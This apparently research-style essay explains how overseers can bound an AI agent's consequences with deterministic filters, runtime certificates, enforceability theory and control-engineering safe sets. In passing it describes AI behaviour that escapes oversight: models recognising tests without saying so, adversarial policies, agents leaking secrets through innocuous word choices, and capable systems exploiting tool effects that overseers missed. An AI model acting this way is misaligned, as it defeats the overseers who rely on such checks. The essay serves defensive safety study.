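# When overseers can ignore an AI's internals and only bound its consequences

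## What it means to oversee an AI by its consequences alone

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions through software tools. It sends an email, edits a file or issues a payment, receives the result, and picks its next action. The agent's overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for it, can try to keep it safe by finding out how the model makes its choices. Consequence-only oversight instead constrains the agent's actions and their effects, without using any evidence about what goes on inside the model.

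Marc Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026) proposes putting a layer of ordinary, deterministic software between an agent and the systems it acts on. In Brooker's example, the layer stops an agent that handles refunds from refunding more than the original purchase price or refunding any order more than once. If an online shop has 1,000 orders of 40 dollars each, the agent can pay out at most 40,000 dollars. That limit holds even if the model misreads the returns policy, a customer tricks it, or it is trying to give the shop's money away. But the limit is high, because the two rules would let the agent refund every order.

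Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release examined the model's internals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while running, into readable sentences. The tool revealed cases in which the model identified its situation as a test without saying so. This affects how much anyone should trust the model's good behaviour in tests. A rule about refunds could not have revealed it, though the finding does not limit how much the model can spend.

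### Policy, environment and filter

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) describe language-model agents in terms that control engineers use for limiting systems they cannot see into. The environment is everything the agent acts on, which in one of their test cases is a small file system. An action is a type of tool call. The file-system agent has six: read, write, delete, send, change permissions, and HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a human. The state is the overseer's summary of the facts that matter at a given moment. Baheri and Wei reduce it to a few yes-or-no entries (four for the file system), such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation for an authorised change. The number of entries stays the same however long the transcript of what the model has read and written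 becomes.

The policy is the rule, known or unknown, that picks the next action. Engineers call it the controller. Under Baheri and Wei's broad definition, a policy may depend on the whole transcript, change over time and act at random, as long as it does not use information from the future. A large language model and a ten-line script both fit this definition.

The filter, also called a gate, a shield or a safety filter, sits between the policy and the environment. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) lets it allow a proposed action, block it, or substitute another. It must respond before the action takes effect. Baheri and Wei's filter amounts to a table of the actions the agent may take in each state, which always include HALT.

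A filter that rejects a proposed action needs a safe alternative, called the fallback. Many software agents can simply stop. A moving machine usually needs a trusted controller to take over. Engineers use the term runtime assurance for guarding an unverified controller in this way while it runs. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. At each step, the filter computes where the policy's proposed action would lead one step ahead and switches to a verified backup policy only when necessary.

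A model's internals are its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations, and the reasoning that many models write out before they act, though researchers disagree about whether written reasoning counts as internal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls it internal reasoning and separates it from actions and final outputs. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) likewise treats written reasoning and activations as two channels of a model's internal workings, and distinguishes a monitor that reads only the text from one that reads both. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, instead groups written reasoning with outputs as "black-box" evidence and reserves "white-box" for methods that inspect activations.

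For bounding consequences, the stricter definition of internals, which includes the model's written reasoning, is the useful one. Suppose a filter lets a risky payment through whenever the model's reasoning looks innocent. Any limit on losses then holds only for models whose reasoning is candid, so the overseer still has to judge the model.

### A claim about every policy

A bound on consequences covers every policy the AI behind the filter could follow. The argument for such a bound is easiest to follow when the overseer knows how likely each result of each action is.

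Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest chance of harm that any policy could bring about within $k$ further actions, starting from state $s$. With no actions left, it is 1 if the harm has already happened and 0 if it has not. It is also 0 once the agent has safely halted. From any other state,

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

Here $D(s)$ is the set of actions the filter permits in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ moves the environment from $s$ to $s'$. The sum gives the chance of eventual harm if the agent takes action $a$ now and the worst permitted action at every later step. The maximum selects the worst action to take now.

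Suppose that in some state the filter permits a read, after which the chance of harm is at most 1 per cent, and a write, after which it is at most 3 per cent. Even a policy that chooses between them at random cannot exceed 3 per cent, because its risk is an average of the two, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it. Baheri and Wei apply this step once for each remaining action to prove the bound for all policies that take only actions the filter permits, including those that use the full history and those that randomise. A policy that always picks the worst permitted action reaches the bound exactly.

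The formula has no term for the AI's policy. Good will, malice, confusion or a customer's trickery can affect which permitted action the AI chooses, but the maximum already covers the worst permitted action. So the overseer does not need to know which of them influenced the choice.

A guarantee that covers only one policy is much weaker than one that covers every policy, even when both give the same number. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never took either of the two harmful routes through their file system. From those logs they computed a certificate, meaning a proved upper limit on a stated harm under listed assumptions, for that agent alone. The limit was zero, and the certificate forbade nothing. When they replaced the agent with an adversarial policy, it caused harm with probability 1. They also used the logs to build a filter that covers every policy, and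 its certificate was zero too. The filter blocked about four of the 96 combinations of state and action, and with it in place the adversary did no harm.

### Where the weight falls

Once the policy has dropped out, the guarantee depends on whether the filter $D$ confines the agent to permitted actions and whether the environment $P$ behaves as the overseer has described it. Baheri and Wei list what this description, the environment model, must get right. The state has to contain every fact that affects what happens next. The list of possible results for each tool call has to be complete, since leaving out a possible result breaks the guarantee, while adding a spurious one only loosens it. Stopping must always be possible and safe. The environment must respond to an action in the same way regardless of who takes it.

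That last assumption is easy to grant for a file system, which deletes a file in the same way for any caller, provided the action records which file. It is much harder to grant for email, because "send an email" may be one action in the overseer's catalogue but covers every email a model could write. If the harm depends on what the recipient does next, a persuasive model and a clumsy one have different probabilities of causing it, so the calculation depends on the policy again. The overseer can divide emails into finer classes, assume the worst about every recipient, or define a narrower harm that does not depend on anyone's reaction, but each option sacrifices some usefulness or scope.

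Brooker similarly cautions in a footnote that limiting which tools an agent can call works only if nobody can use those tools to cause unexpected side effects. Brooker thinks the builders of cloud services have mostly prevented this already, because they assume clients have bad intentions.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more worried, mainly because a sufficiently advanced system might find strategies that humans could neither think of in advance nor recognise in progress. His *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) separates controlling an AI's motives from controlling its options, which depend on its capabilities and its environment. The proof of a bound remains valid for a more capable AI, because the maximum already covers every permitted choice. But the overseer has less reason to believe the environment model, because a more capable AI is more likely to find tool behaviour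 that the model leaves out. Carlsmith concludes that controlling options is most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and that superintelligent ones will probably also require a mature science of controlling motives. That seems right for an agent with free access to a company's network, but it is less obvious for one that can only issue refunds under two fixed rules.

### Why overseers want such a bound

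Baheri and Wei start by noting that the model inside an agent is opaque and that developers replace it within months, so a safety argument about one particular model is soon out of date. A bound that covers every policy still holds after the replacement, as long as the environment, the interface, the permissions, the summary of the state and the definition of harm stay the same.

Baheri and Wei tested this by building one filter from a scripted agent's logs, then running the script and six configurations of small open-weight language models behind it. Without the filter, the seven controllers ranged from never causing harm to causing it in 84.7 per cent of runs. With it, none caused harm in 1,050 runs. The theorem implies this result if its assumptions hold. Because Baheri and Wei built the sandbox themselves, the result is better evidence that the method works as designed than that real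 environments meet those assumptions. The filter also did not make up for a lack of competence. In one configuration, the smallest model never completed the task with or without it.

Brooker argues that people use agents for their flexibility, and that trying to guarantee safety by constraining how an agent thinks works against that flexibility. In Brooker's view, careful prompting and alignment work are valuable and help agents succeed more often, but the safety guarantee has to come from external limits on an agent's side effects.

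Many overseers have little choice but to ignore a model's internals. A company that rents a model sees only what the vendor exposes, which *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys. OpenAI returns summaries of its models' reasoning and withholds the original text. Google's API returns only a cryptographic signature of the reasoning. Anthropic offers settings that return the raw text, a summary, or only a signature. No vendor sells activation monitoring through its API. OpenAI reports that reading a model's reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching its actions, but a deployer who accepts this may still have no access to the reasoning.

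### Preventing an action and watching it

Ignoring an AI's internals does not by itself prevent anything. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that see only user messages, tool calls and outputs, with the agent's reasoning removed. Each monitor gives a completed run a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The monitor uses the same kind of evidence as a filter, but it scores the run only after the agent has acted, so it cannot limit what the agent does in that run.

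*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight and calls the two together supervision. Control operates before or during an action and aims to prevent failure. Oversight detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives against repeating them, usually afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. By these definitions, a filter is a control, and consequence-only oversight, despite its name, depends mostly on control. Monitoring can help prevent failures only by triggering something that acts, and the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as a trigger for automated safeguards or human review.

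The word "control" is also used more narrowly in the field of AI control, which evaluates safeguards assuming that the model may be working against them.

Control and oversight fail for different reasons. Drawing on control theory, Manheim and Homewood say a controller needs a known system and sufficient feedback. They think it is impossible to design controls that contain failures when the context changes or the scope of action is unlimited. Oversight after the fact works only if someone detects the failure while it can still be remedied. For example, a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer if it spots the fraud in time. Stating that a human is in the loop does not show that any of these requirements is met.

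Harms within the same deployment can differ in whether they meet the requirements. Ray considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. It must keep each recipient's daily total under a cap, send nothing after the user revokes access, and never email personal information to anyone not on an approved list. A filter with accurate records can check the first two rules exactly. The third requires a classifier to judge whether a message contains personal information, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

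An overseer who wants to rely on consequences alone therefore has six conditions to check, harm by harm:

- A blockable harm: a filter can recognise the harmful action and stop it before it takes effect.
- A sound environment model: the overseer's description includes everything that each action can do in each state.
- Reversibility: the overseer knows which effects someone can still undo, and for how long.
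- Limited speed: little harm can build up before an intervention takes effect.
- True observation: the state on which the filter relies matches what has actually happened.
- A stable boundary: the agent cannot alter the tools, permissions or surroundings that the bound takes for granted.

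## State the harm and check that a filter could block it

An overseer usually first states a worry as a requirement, such as "the agent must not leak customer data" or "the agent must pay our suppliers". A filter has access only to the proposed action and a record of what has happened so far, so the overseer must restate the worry as a rule about such records. Some worries cannot be restated this way, and computer scientists worked out most of the reasons long before language-model agents existed.

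### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents a requirement as the set of all program runs that comply with it. A run is everything the program does once it starts, and it may go on forever.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, for example that two programs never write to the same file at once. If a run breaks the rule, it does so at a definite step, and nothing that follows can repair it. In symbols, $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

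$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation. "Never pay a supplier more than 500 dollars in a day" is a safety property, because the payment that crosses the limit settles the matter.

A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, for example that every supplier eventually gets paid. Formally, every finite history $\alpha$ has some continuation $\beta$ such that $\alpha\beta$ complies. However long the agent has delayed payment, it might still pay later, so no finite record proves a violation.

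Real requirements often mix safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part consists of the runs that never reach a point after which compliance is impossible. For example, an agent that handles returns might be told to refund only goods that the warehouse has received and to answer every customer. A filter can enforce the refund rule, but making sure every customer gets an answer requires some other arrangement, such as a staff member who picks up neglected messages.

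### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) concerns monitors that follow a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program would do later or would have done in other circumstances, so it must accept or reject each run on its own. It must reject a forbidden history even if later steps would have made it acceptable, because the program might stop before taking them, and it must do so within a finite number of steps. Schneider derives from these restrictions that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so an overseer can write a separate rule for each harm.

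One of Schneider's examples is a seller who takes payment for a service. A monitor can ensure that, once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except deliver. It cannot ensure delivery, because a seller who does nothing also complies. An AI agent can also comply by doing nothing. If the agent issues refunds, this slows service. But when an agent watches a patient's readings and calls a nurse, the harm is its failure to act, so a filter that halts the agent causes that harm.

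Blocking unsafe actions also does little to help agents complete their tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of agents that carry out transactions through tools. When 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes.

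A monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Adding a deadline to the liveness property "every customer gets a reply" produces "every customer gets a reply within 24 hours", which is a safety property because a run breaks it at a definite moment. But a monitor cannot stop time from passing, and if the agent has not replied by the 24th hour, terminating it only makes the failure certain. Schneider points out that counting steps instead of seconds avoids this problem. A monitor can enforce "reply before taking 50 further actions" by stopping the agent at the fiftieth, although the customer may still be waiting.

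### What a monitor gains by holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Edit Automata* (2003) describes monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert their own, as well as terminate the program. Their *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) proves that these powers let monitors enforce more than safety properties.

An edit automaton is a monitor that can hold back a program's actions while responding as if they had gone through, then release them once the held sequence complies with the rule. Databases use the same idea when they keep a transaction's changes in a separate file until the transaction is complete. For example, a rule might require any program that does anything to eventually write an audit entry. A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce this rule, because the program may act first and never write the entry. An edit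 automaton can enforce it by holding every action until the entry appears.

This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so on a compliant run the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it is holding. Every safety property is a renewal property, but some liveness properties are not. For example, a program required to close every file it opens might always open a new one before closing the previous one. Each file eventually gets closed, but there is never a moment when all of them are closed, so the monitor can't release the actions it is holding.

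The 2005 paper describes the limitation that matters most for AI agents. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send it, because no reply will come unless the email is really sent. So an overseer can hold back a whole session of edits to a private copy of some files, but not a whole negotiation with a supplier.

### Ray's theorem for irreversible actions

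Ray asks which rules can still be enforced when a filter must decide on each action before it takes effect and the action can't be undone. The filter must be sound, meaning that whatever the agent proposes, the resulting history never breaks the rule. It must also be transparent, meaning that as long as the agent's proposals comply, the filter lets each one through immediately and unchanged.

Ray's Theorem 1 covers any rule that at least one run satisfies. A deterministic filter can enforce such a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the filter can recognise which finite histories are still permitted.

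One direction of the proof constructs a filter that tracks the history and refuses any action that would turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. A run can break a safety property only by taking such an action, so the filter is sound. It never refuses compliant proposals, so it is also transparent.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless run $x$ breaks it, although every finite beginning of $x$ could be extended to a compliant run. Let an agent propose the actions of $x$ one at a time. Some compliant run starts with the same first action, so transparency requires the filter to allow it. The same holds for every later action, because the history so far plus the new proposal matches the beginning of some compliant run, and the filter has no other information. The filter therefore allows all of $x$, so it is not sound. Ray shows that neither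 refusing at random nor substituting other actions avoids this argument. The filter must also be able to recognise permitted histories, because its refusals already separate them from forbidden ones.

Ray's counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An agent that pays and then confirms has complied, so a transparent filter must allow the payment. But if the agent never confirms, the money has already gone. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. That might work if the confirmation is an entry in the company's own ledger, but not if it is a receipt from the payee, who will not send one before the money arrives.

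The theorem does not rule out filters that sometimes interfere with compliant behaviour. For example, the overseer could forbid a second payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This is a safety property, and a filter can enforce it by tracking whether a confirmation is outstanding. It does not guarantee that every payment is confirmed, but it ensures that at most one is unconfirmed at any time. It also prevents an agent from making two payments and then confirming both, which the original rule allowed.

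### Three rules for an email-and-payments assistant

Ray's assistant has to obey a transfer cap, a revocation rule and a rule on personal information.

To enforce the cap, the filter keeps a separate running total for each recipient each day. If the cap is $500 and a recipient has already received $420 today, the filter allows a transfer of $80 but refuses one of $100. Each day's total starts at zero, so no total ever has to go down. The date has to come from a trusted clock.

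A filter can enforce this rule perfectly and still allow the harm the overseer wants to prevent. The cap applies to each recipient, so an assistant that pays 40 recipients can send 20,000 dollars in a day. An overseer who wants to limit the company's total loss also needs a running total across all recipients.

For revoked access, the filter needs to store only one yes-or-no fact. Schneider discusses a rule of the same form: a program may send nothing after it has read a file. Schneider warns that "send" is hard to define because a program may have many ways to send messages, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the definition must include them all. An office assistant, for example, can send text to other people in a calendar invitation or in the reference line of a bank transfer.

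The rule on personal information relies on a classifier's judgements, which Theorem 1 takes as given. If those judgements were always right, the rule would be as enforceable as the cap. If the classifier can make mistakes, Ray's results limit only the probability of a miss, under further assumptions.

Even when a filter can enforce a set of rules, the overseer may not be able to analyse them. One basic check is whether the rules can ever block anything, since a drafting error might produce a rule that never applies. Ray proves that no general procedure can perform this check if the rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so the procedure would also have to determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

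Ray also describes a narrower language for which the check is always possible, although it may take a long time. In this language, counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient has separate counters. A counter's exact value no longer matters once it passes the largest number in any rule, and checking one recipient is enough because recipients do not affect one another. The transfer cap and the revocation rule can both be written in this language, but a cap on payments minus money returned cannot, because that total can fall. A filter could still enforce that cap, but the analysis would no longer be guaranteed to give an answer.

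### Events that a filter can observe but not stop

In Ray's theorem, every entry in the history is a proposal that the filter could have refused. In practice, an agent's environment also changes on its own, such as when a customer replies, a server fails or midnight passes. Control engineers have dealt with such events since the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) surveys a theory of systems such as factories and communication networks, where machines may break down or messages may arrive unpredictably.

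The theory separates events that a controller can prevent from those that it cannot. Let $L$ be the set of histories that can physically happen, $K$ the set of histories that the rule permits, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of events that nobody can prevent. Assume that every beginning of a permitted history is itself permitted. Then $K$ is controllable if

$$K\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq K.$$

If the rule permits a history and an unpreventable event can come next, the rule must also permit the history with that event added. Otherwise the event could break the rule and the filter could not block it.

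Suppose an agent pays bills from an account that must never be overdrawn, and the bank will take a single charge of up to 50 dollars at a time it chooses. The account holds 120 dollars and the agent proposes to pay 100. The payment would leave 20 dollars, which breaks no rule, but the charge could then bring the balance to minus 30. The rule "never overdrawn" is therefore not controllable. A stricter rule, that every payment must leave at least 50 dollars until the charge has arrived, is controllable. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) shows that deciding whether a suitable controller exists means finding the largest controllable set of histories inside the permitted set. Here the 50-dollar margin defines that set. In some cases, the only controllable option may be an agent that does nothing.

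*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) brings the distinction into Schneider's theory of monitors and illustrates it with two rules about time. The first forbids logging in for three time units after a failed attempt. A monitor can enforce this rule by refusing the login, even though it cannot prevent the failed attempt or the passage of time. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor cannot enforce this rule, because the violation occurs when time runs out, which the monitor cannot prevent.

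Basin and colleagues prove exactly which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only stop a system. Every violation must become irreparable at an event the monitor could have stopped. A computer must be able to determine whether a finite history can still be part of a compliant run, and the empty history must comply. An algorithm can always check whether a rule meets these conditions if the rule needs only a fixed amount of memory, though large rules can take a lot of computation. No algorithm can do this for every rule that needs an unlimited stack, the kind of memory a system uses to undo its steps in reverse order.

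Ray's cap and revocation rules pass this test. Midnight only renews the allowance. The user's revoking access doesn't by itself break the revocation rule, and the filter can refuse any email that would.

A filter can sometimes prevent a missed deadline if its fallback does more than stop the agent. For example, if an agent has not answered a customer after 23 hours, the filter could pass the message to a member of staff. The filter must be able to carry out the fallback, and Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may lack the secret keys that an action needs. It must also act while there is still time, and control engineers use safe sets to work out when that is.

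### Secrets and comparisons between runs

Suppose an agent knows whether its company will accept a takeover bid and answers routine emails from outsiders. It opens with "Dear" when the company will accept and with "Hello" when it will not. Each email is harmless, and an inspector who read everything the agent did in one run would find nothing wrong. The leak is the difference between what the agent wrote and what it would have written if the secret had been different.

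The requirement "no secret influences what outsiders see" is therefore not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. A property is a set of acceptable runs, but whether a run is acceptable under this requirement depends on which other runs are possible. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later called such requirements hyperproperties.

A filter can even cause an information leak. Removing runs never breaks a safety property, because the remaining runs already complied. Schneider points out that this does not hold for information flow. If the agent chooses its greeting by tossing a coin, outsiders learn nothing from the greeting. If a filter then blocks "Hello" whenever the company will accept the bid, the greeting starts to reveal the secret.

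An overseer does not need to enforce the requirement exactly. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule, which guarantees secrecy but also forbids some harmless behaviour. The ban on sending after reading a file can serve as such a rule. Suppose the agent can learn the secret only by opening a certain file, and that from then on the filter blocks everything an outsider could observe. Two runs that differ only in the file's contents are then identical until the agent opens it, and outsiders observe nothing in either run afterwards. The runs therefore look the same from outside, and the filter never has to compare them.

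Finer rules label secret data and track where it goes, so that the filter blocks only output that might depend on it. This helps less with a language model than with ordinary software. Anything the model writes after reading a secret might depend on the secret, so without evidence about the model's internals, the label has to spread to all its later output.

The same approach can replace the classifier in Ray's rule about personal information. Once the assistant has opened any record marked as personal, the filter lets it email only approved recipients until someone starts a new session with no memory of the old one. A filter can check this exactly if the marks are correct and the filter covers every way of sending. The rule would barely limit an assistant that summarises staff files, but it would make a sales assistant that looks up each customer before replying useless, unless the overseer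 also approved that customer's address for the session.

### From a vague harm to a rule

Suppose an overseer's worry is that an agent might pester customers. The following steps turn it into something a filter can check.

1. **Describe the harm as an entry in the record.** Pestering might become "a third message to a customer who has not replied to the last two". This ignores a single rude message, and the overseer should write that omission down.
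2. **Find the moment of violation.** Here it is the sending of the third message. If no finite record could prove the harm, the overseer can limit how much may be outstanding at once, as with unconfirmed payments, or give the duty to a person.
3. **Check that the filter can refuse the step that completes the harm.** It can refuse to send a message. It cannot control when customers reply, but a reply only allows more messages. If an event outside its control could complete the harm, the rule would need a margin, like the 50 dollars kept for the bank charge.
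4. **Check that one run is enough to show the harm.** For pestering it is. A harm that consists in a difference between runs needs a stricter substitute.
5. **List every tool that can cause the event.** The agent may reach customers by email, text message and chat, and a change to an order may trigger an automatic notice.
6. **Decide what the filter must remember.** It needs the number of messages since the customer's last reply. Resetting a counter would take the rule outside Ray's analysable language, but starting a new counter after each reply has the same effect, just as a new day starts a new total. The count of replies should come from the mail server, not from the agent.
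7. **Try the rule on sample histories.** It should reject the harmful ones and allow ordinary work.

A filter enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one, so a person who understands the original worry should also read the finished rule, especially if a language model drafted it. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. They rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

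## Build a filter when the environment's behaviour is known

The rule "never hit the wall" defines the harm but not when a filter must intervene. A car two feet from a wall travelling at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken the rule, but no brakes could stop it in time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to distinguish the states that comply with a rule from the safe set, the smaller set of states from which the fallback can still prevent the harm. If the overseer knows how the environment responds to every action, a filter can keep the agent inside the safe set whatever policy the agent follows.

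### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for such a filter is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers introduced in the 1990s. An unverified primary controller, which can be a neural network, a human pilot or complicated software, normally runs the system. A trusted fallback controller only has to keep the system safe. A monitor checks the system's state and the primary controller's commands, and if it predicts a safety violation, switching logic gives control to the fallback. Engineers have to verify the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, but not the primary controller, which may be far more complex.

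The designer must also decide when the fallback gives control back. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the primary controller may steer the system back toward it. The resulting rapid switching can wear out motors and jolt passengers. Some designs therefore keep the fallback in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a human assessing the problem.

At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved that Simplex works for drones with any primary controller, using software that checks each step of a proof. Their general rule reduces safety to three claims:

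1. The system starts in a safe state.
2. While the primary controller is in charge, the system stays safe between one check and the next, and whenever a check fails, the system is in a state that the fallback can handle.
3. From any such state, the fallback keeps the system safe.

The second claim depends on how often the monitor checks. In one example, one drone follows another and must not get too close. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that it held only if the time between checks stayed below a certain limit, so a designer would have to keep within that limit.

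### The filter condition and its proof

Let $x_t$ be the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action that the policy proposes, and $u_t$ the action that the filter sends to the environment. The disturbance $w_t$ stands for everything else that can affect the next state, such as a gust of wind. The environment model is a function $f$ with

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad w_t \in W,$$

where $W$ is the set of disturbances that the overseer considers possible. Let $F$ be the set of states in which the harm has happened, and $g(x)$ the fallback's action in state $x$. The safe set $\Omega$ must have two properties:

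$$\Omega \cap F = \varnothing, \qquad f(x, g(x), w) \in \Omega \ \text{ for all } x \in \Omega \text{ and } w \in W.$$

The first means that no safe state is a harmful one. The second means that the fallback, started in a safe state, always leads to another safe state. The filter then follows one rule:

$$u_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } f(x_t, a_t, w) \in \Omega \text{ for every } w \in W,\\ g(x_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

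If the system starts in $\Omega$, it stays there for ever. The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in $\Omega$ at step $t$. If the filter allows the policy's proposal, the next state is in $\Omega$, because the filter has checked every possible disturbance. If the filter rejects the proposal, the fallback acts, and the second property of $\Omega$ guarantees that the next state is in $\Omega$ too. In both cases, the system is in $\Omega$ at step $t+1$. Since $\Omega$ contains no harmful state, the harm never happens.

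Like Baheri and Wei's bound, this result holds however the policy chose $a_t$. Here the overseer does not need probabilities either, only a complete list of what might happen. But the proof uses four facts about the world:

- Known dynamics: the filter uses $f$ to predict where a proposal leads, and the overseer uses $f$ to show that the fallback stays in $\Omega$.
- Bounded disturbances: both halves of the proof cover only the disturbances in $W$. A stronger gust than any in $W$ could carry the system out of the safe set.
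- A correct state estimate: the filter makes its prediction from $x_t$. If the system is really somewhere else, the prediction is about the wrong situation.
- A working fallback: when the filter rejects a proposal, safety depends entirely on $g$ doing what the overseer expects.

The filter must also finish its calculation before the action is due.

An overseer can relax some of these requirements by checking more cases. If a sensor is accurate only to within a metre, the filter can test the proposal from every position within a metre of the reading. If the model $f$ is slightly wrong, the overseer can treat the error as another disturbance and enlarge $W$. Enlarging $W$ shrinks the safe set, and if $W$ is large enough, no state is safe, so the filter can't guarantee anything.

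### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². A car with speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $b$ needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, which here is $400/10 = 40$ metres. The fallback is to brake as hard as possible. The safe set is every combination of speed and distance to the wall in which the distance is at least $v^2/2b$.

The policy now asks to accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, after which the filter will check again. During that time the car would travel

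$$20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.1^2 = 2.015 \text{ metres}$$

and reach 20.3 m/s. From that speed it would need $20.3^2/10 \approx 41.21$ metres to stop. The filter must therefore require about 43.2 metres of free road before it allows the acceleration.

With 43 metres free, the filter rejects the request to accelerate and brakes instead, and the car stops with three metres to spare. If the filter had let the car accelerate and then braked, the car would have hit the wall at about 1.5 m/s. The filter would have allowed a request to hold the speed at 20 m/s, because that requires only 42 metres. A filter that only checked whether the next step would hit the wall would let the car accelerate until it was about two metres from the wall.

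All these figures assume the brakes deliver 5 m/s². If a wet road might reduce this to 4 m/s², the filter must use 4, and the acceleration then requires about 53.5 metres. If the distance sensor might also be wrong by a metre, the requirement rises to about 54.5 metres. These margins serve the same purpose as the 50 dollars the bill-paying agent had to leave in its account for a bank charge.

### Computing the safe set

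The car's safe set follows from a formula in any physics textbook. For more complicated systems, engineers often use reachability analysis, which works backwards from the harm. Start with $\Omega_0$, all the states in which the harm has not happened. Then repeatedly remove every state from which no action is certain to keep the system in the set:

$$\Omega_{k+1} = \{x \in \Omega_k : \text{for some } u,\ f(x,u,w) \in \Omega_k \text{ for every } w \in W\}.$$

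For the car, the first round removes states in which it will hit the wall within one step whatever it does, the second removes states in which it will hit the wall within two steps, and so on. If a round removes nothing, the remaining states form the largest safe set. The overseer can build a fallback by choosing, in each remaining state, an action that keeps the system in the set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a related method that gives each state a number measuring how badly the system will break the rule from there, even under the best control.

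A computer usually does these calculations on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, the car's speed and position require 10,000 grid points. A robot arm with six variables requires a trillion. A detailed model of an F-16 fighter has 16 variables and would require $10^{32}$ points, far more than any computer could store.

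### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes the safe set with a formula instead of a grid. It is a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter allows an action only if

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The safety margin $h$ may shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left, and it can't shrink at all once it reaches zero.

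For the car, $h$ can be the spare stopping distance, $h = s - v^2/2b$, where $s$ is the free road. If the car accelerates at rate $a$, then $\dot h = -v(1 + a/b)$, and the condition becomes

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

When no spare distance is left, the formula permits only $a \le -b$, which is full braking. With more room, the filter can choose the permitted acceleration closest to the request. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 60 metres of free road, 20 of them spare. The limit on $a$ is then zero, so if the request is to accelerate at 3 m/s², the filter keeps the car at a constant speed instead. This is smoother than switching suddenly to full brakes. With this $\alpha$, the car needs 72 metres of free road before it may accelerate at 3 m/s². Raising $\alpha$ to 10 per second reduces this to 43.2 metres, about the same distance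 as with the filter that checks every 0.1 seconds.

Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part. The distance to the wall does not work, because its rate of change depends only on the car's present speed, which the filter can't change instantly. There must also always be an available action that satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues describe finding a large safe set with this property as the main challenge of the method. When polynomials describe the system, computers can search for such functions automatically, but the search takes a moderate to large amount of computation.

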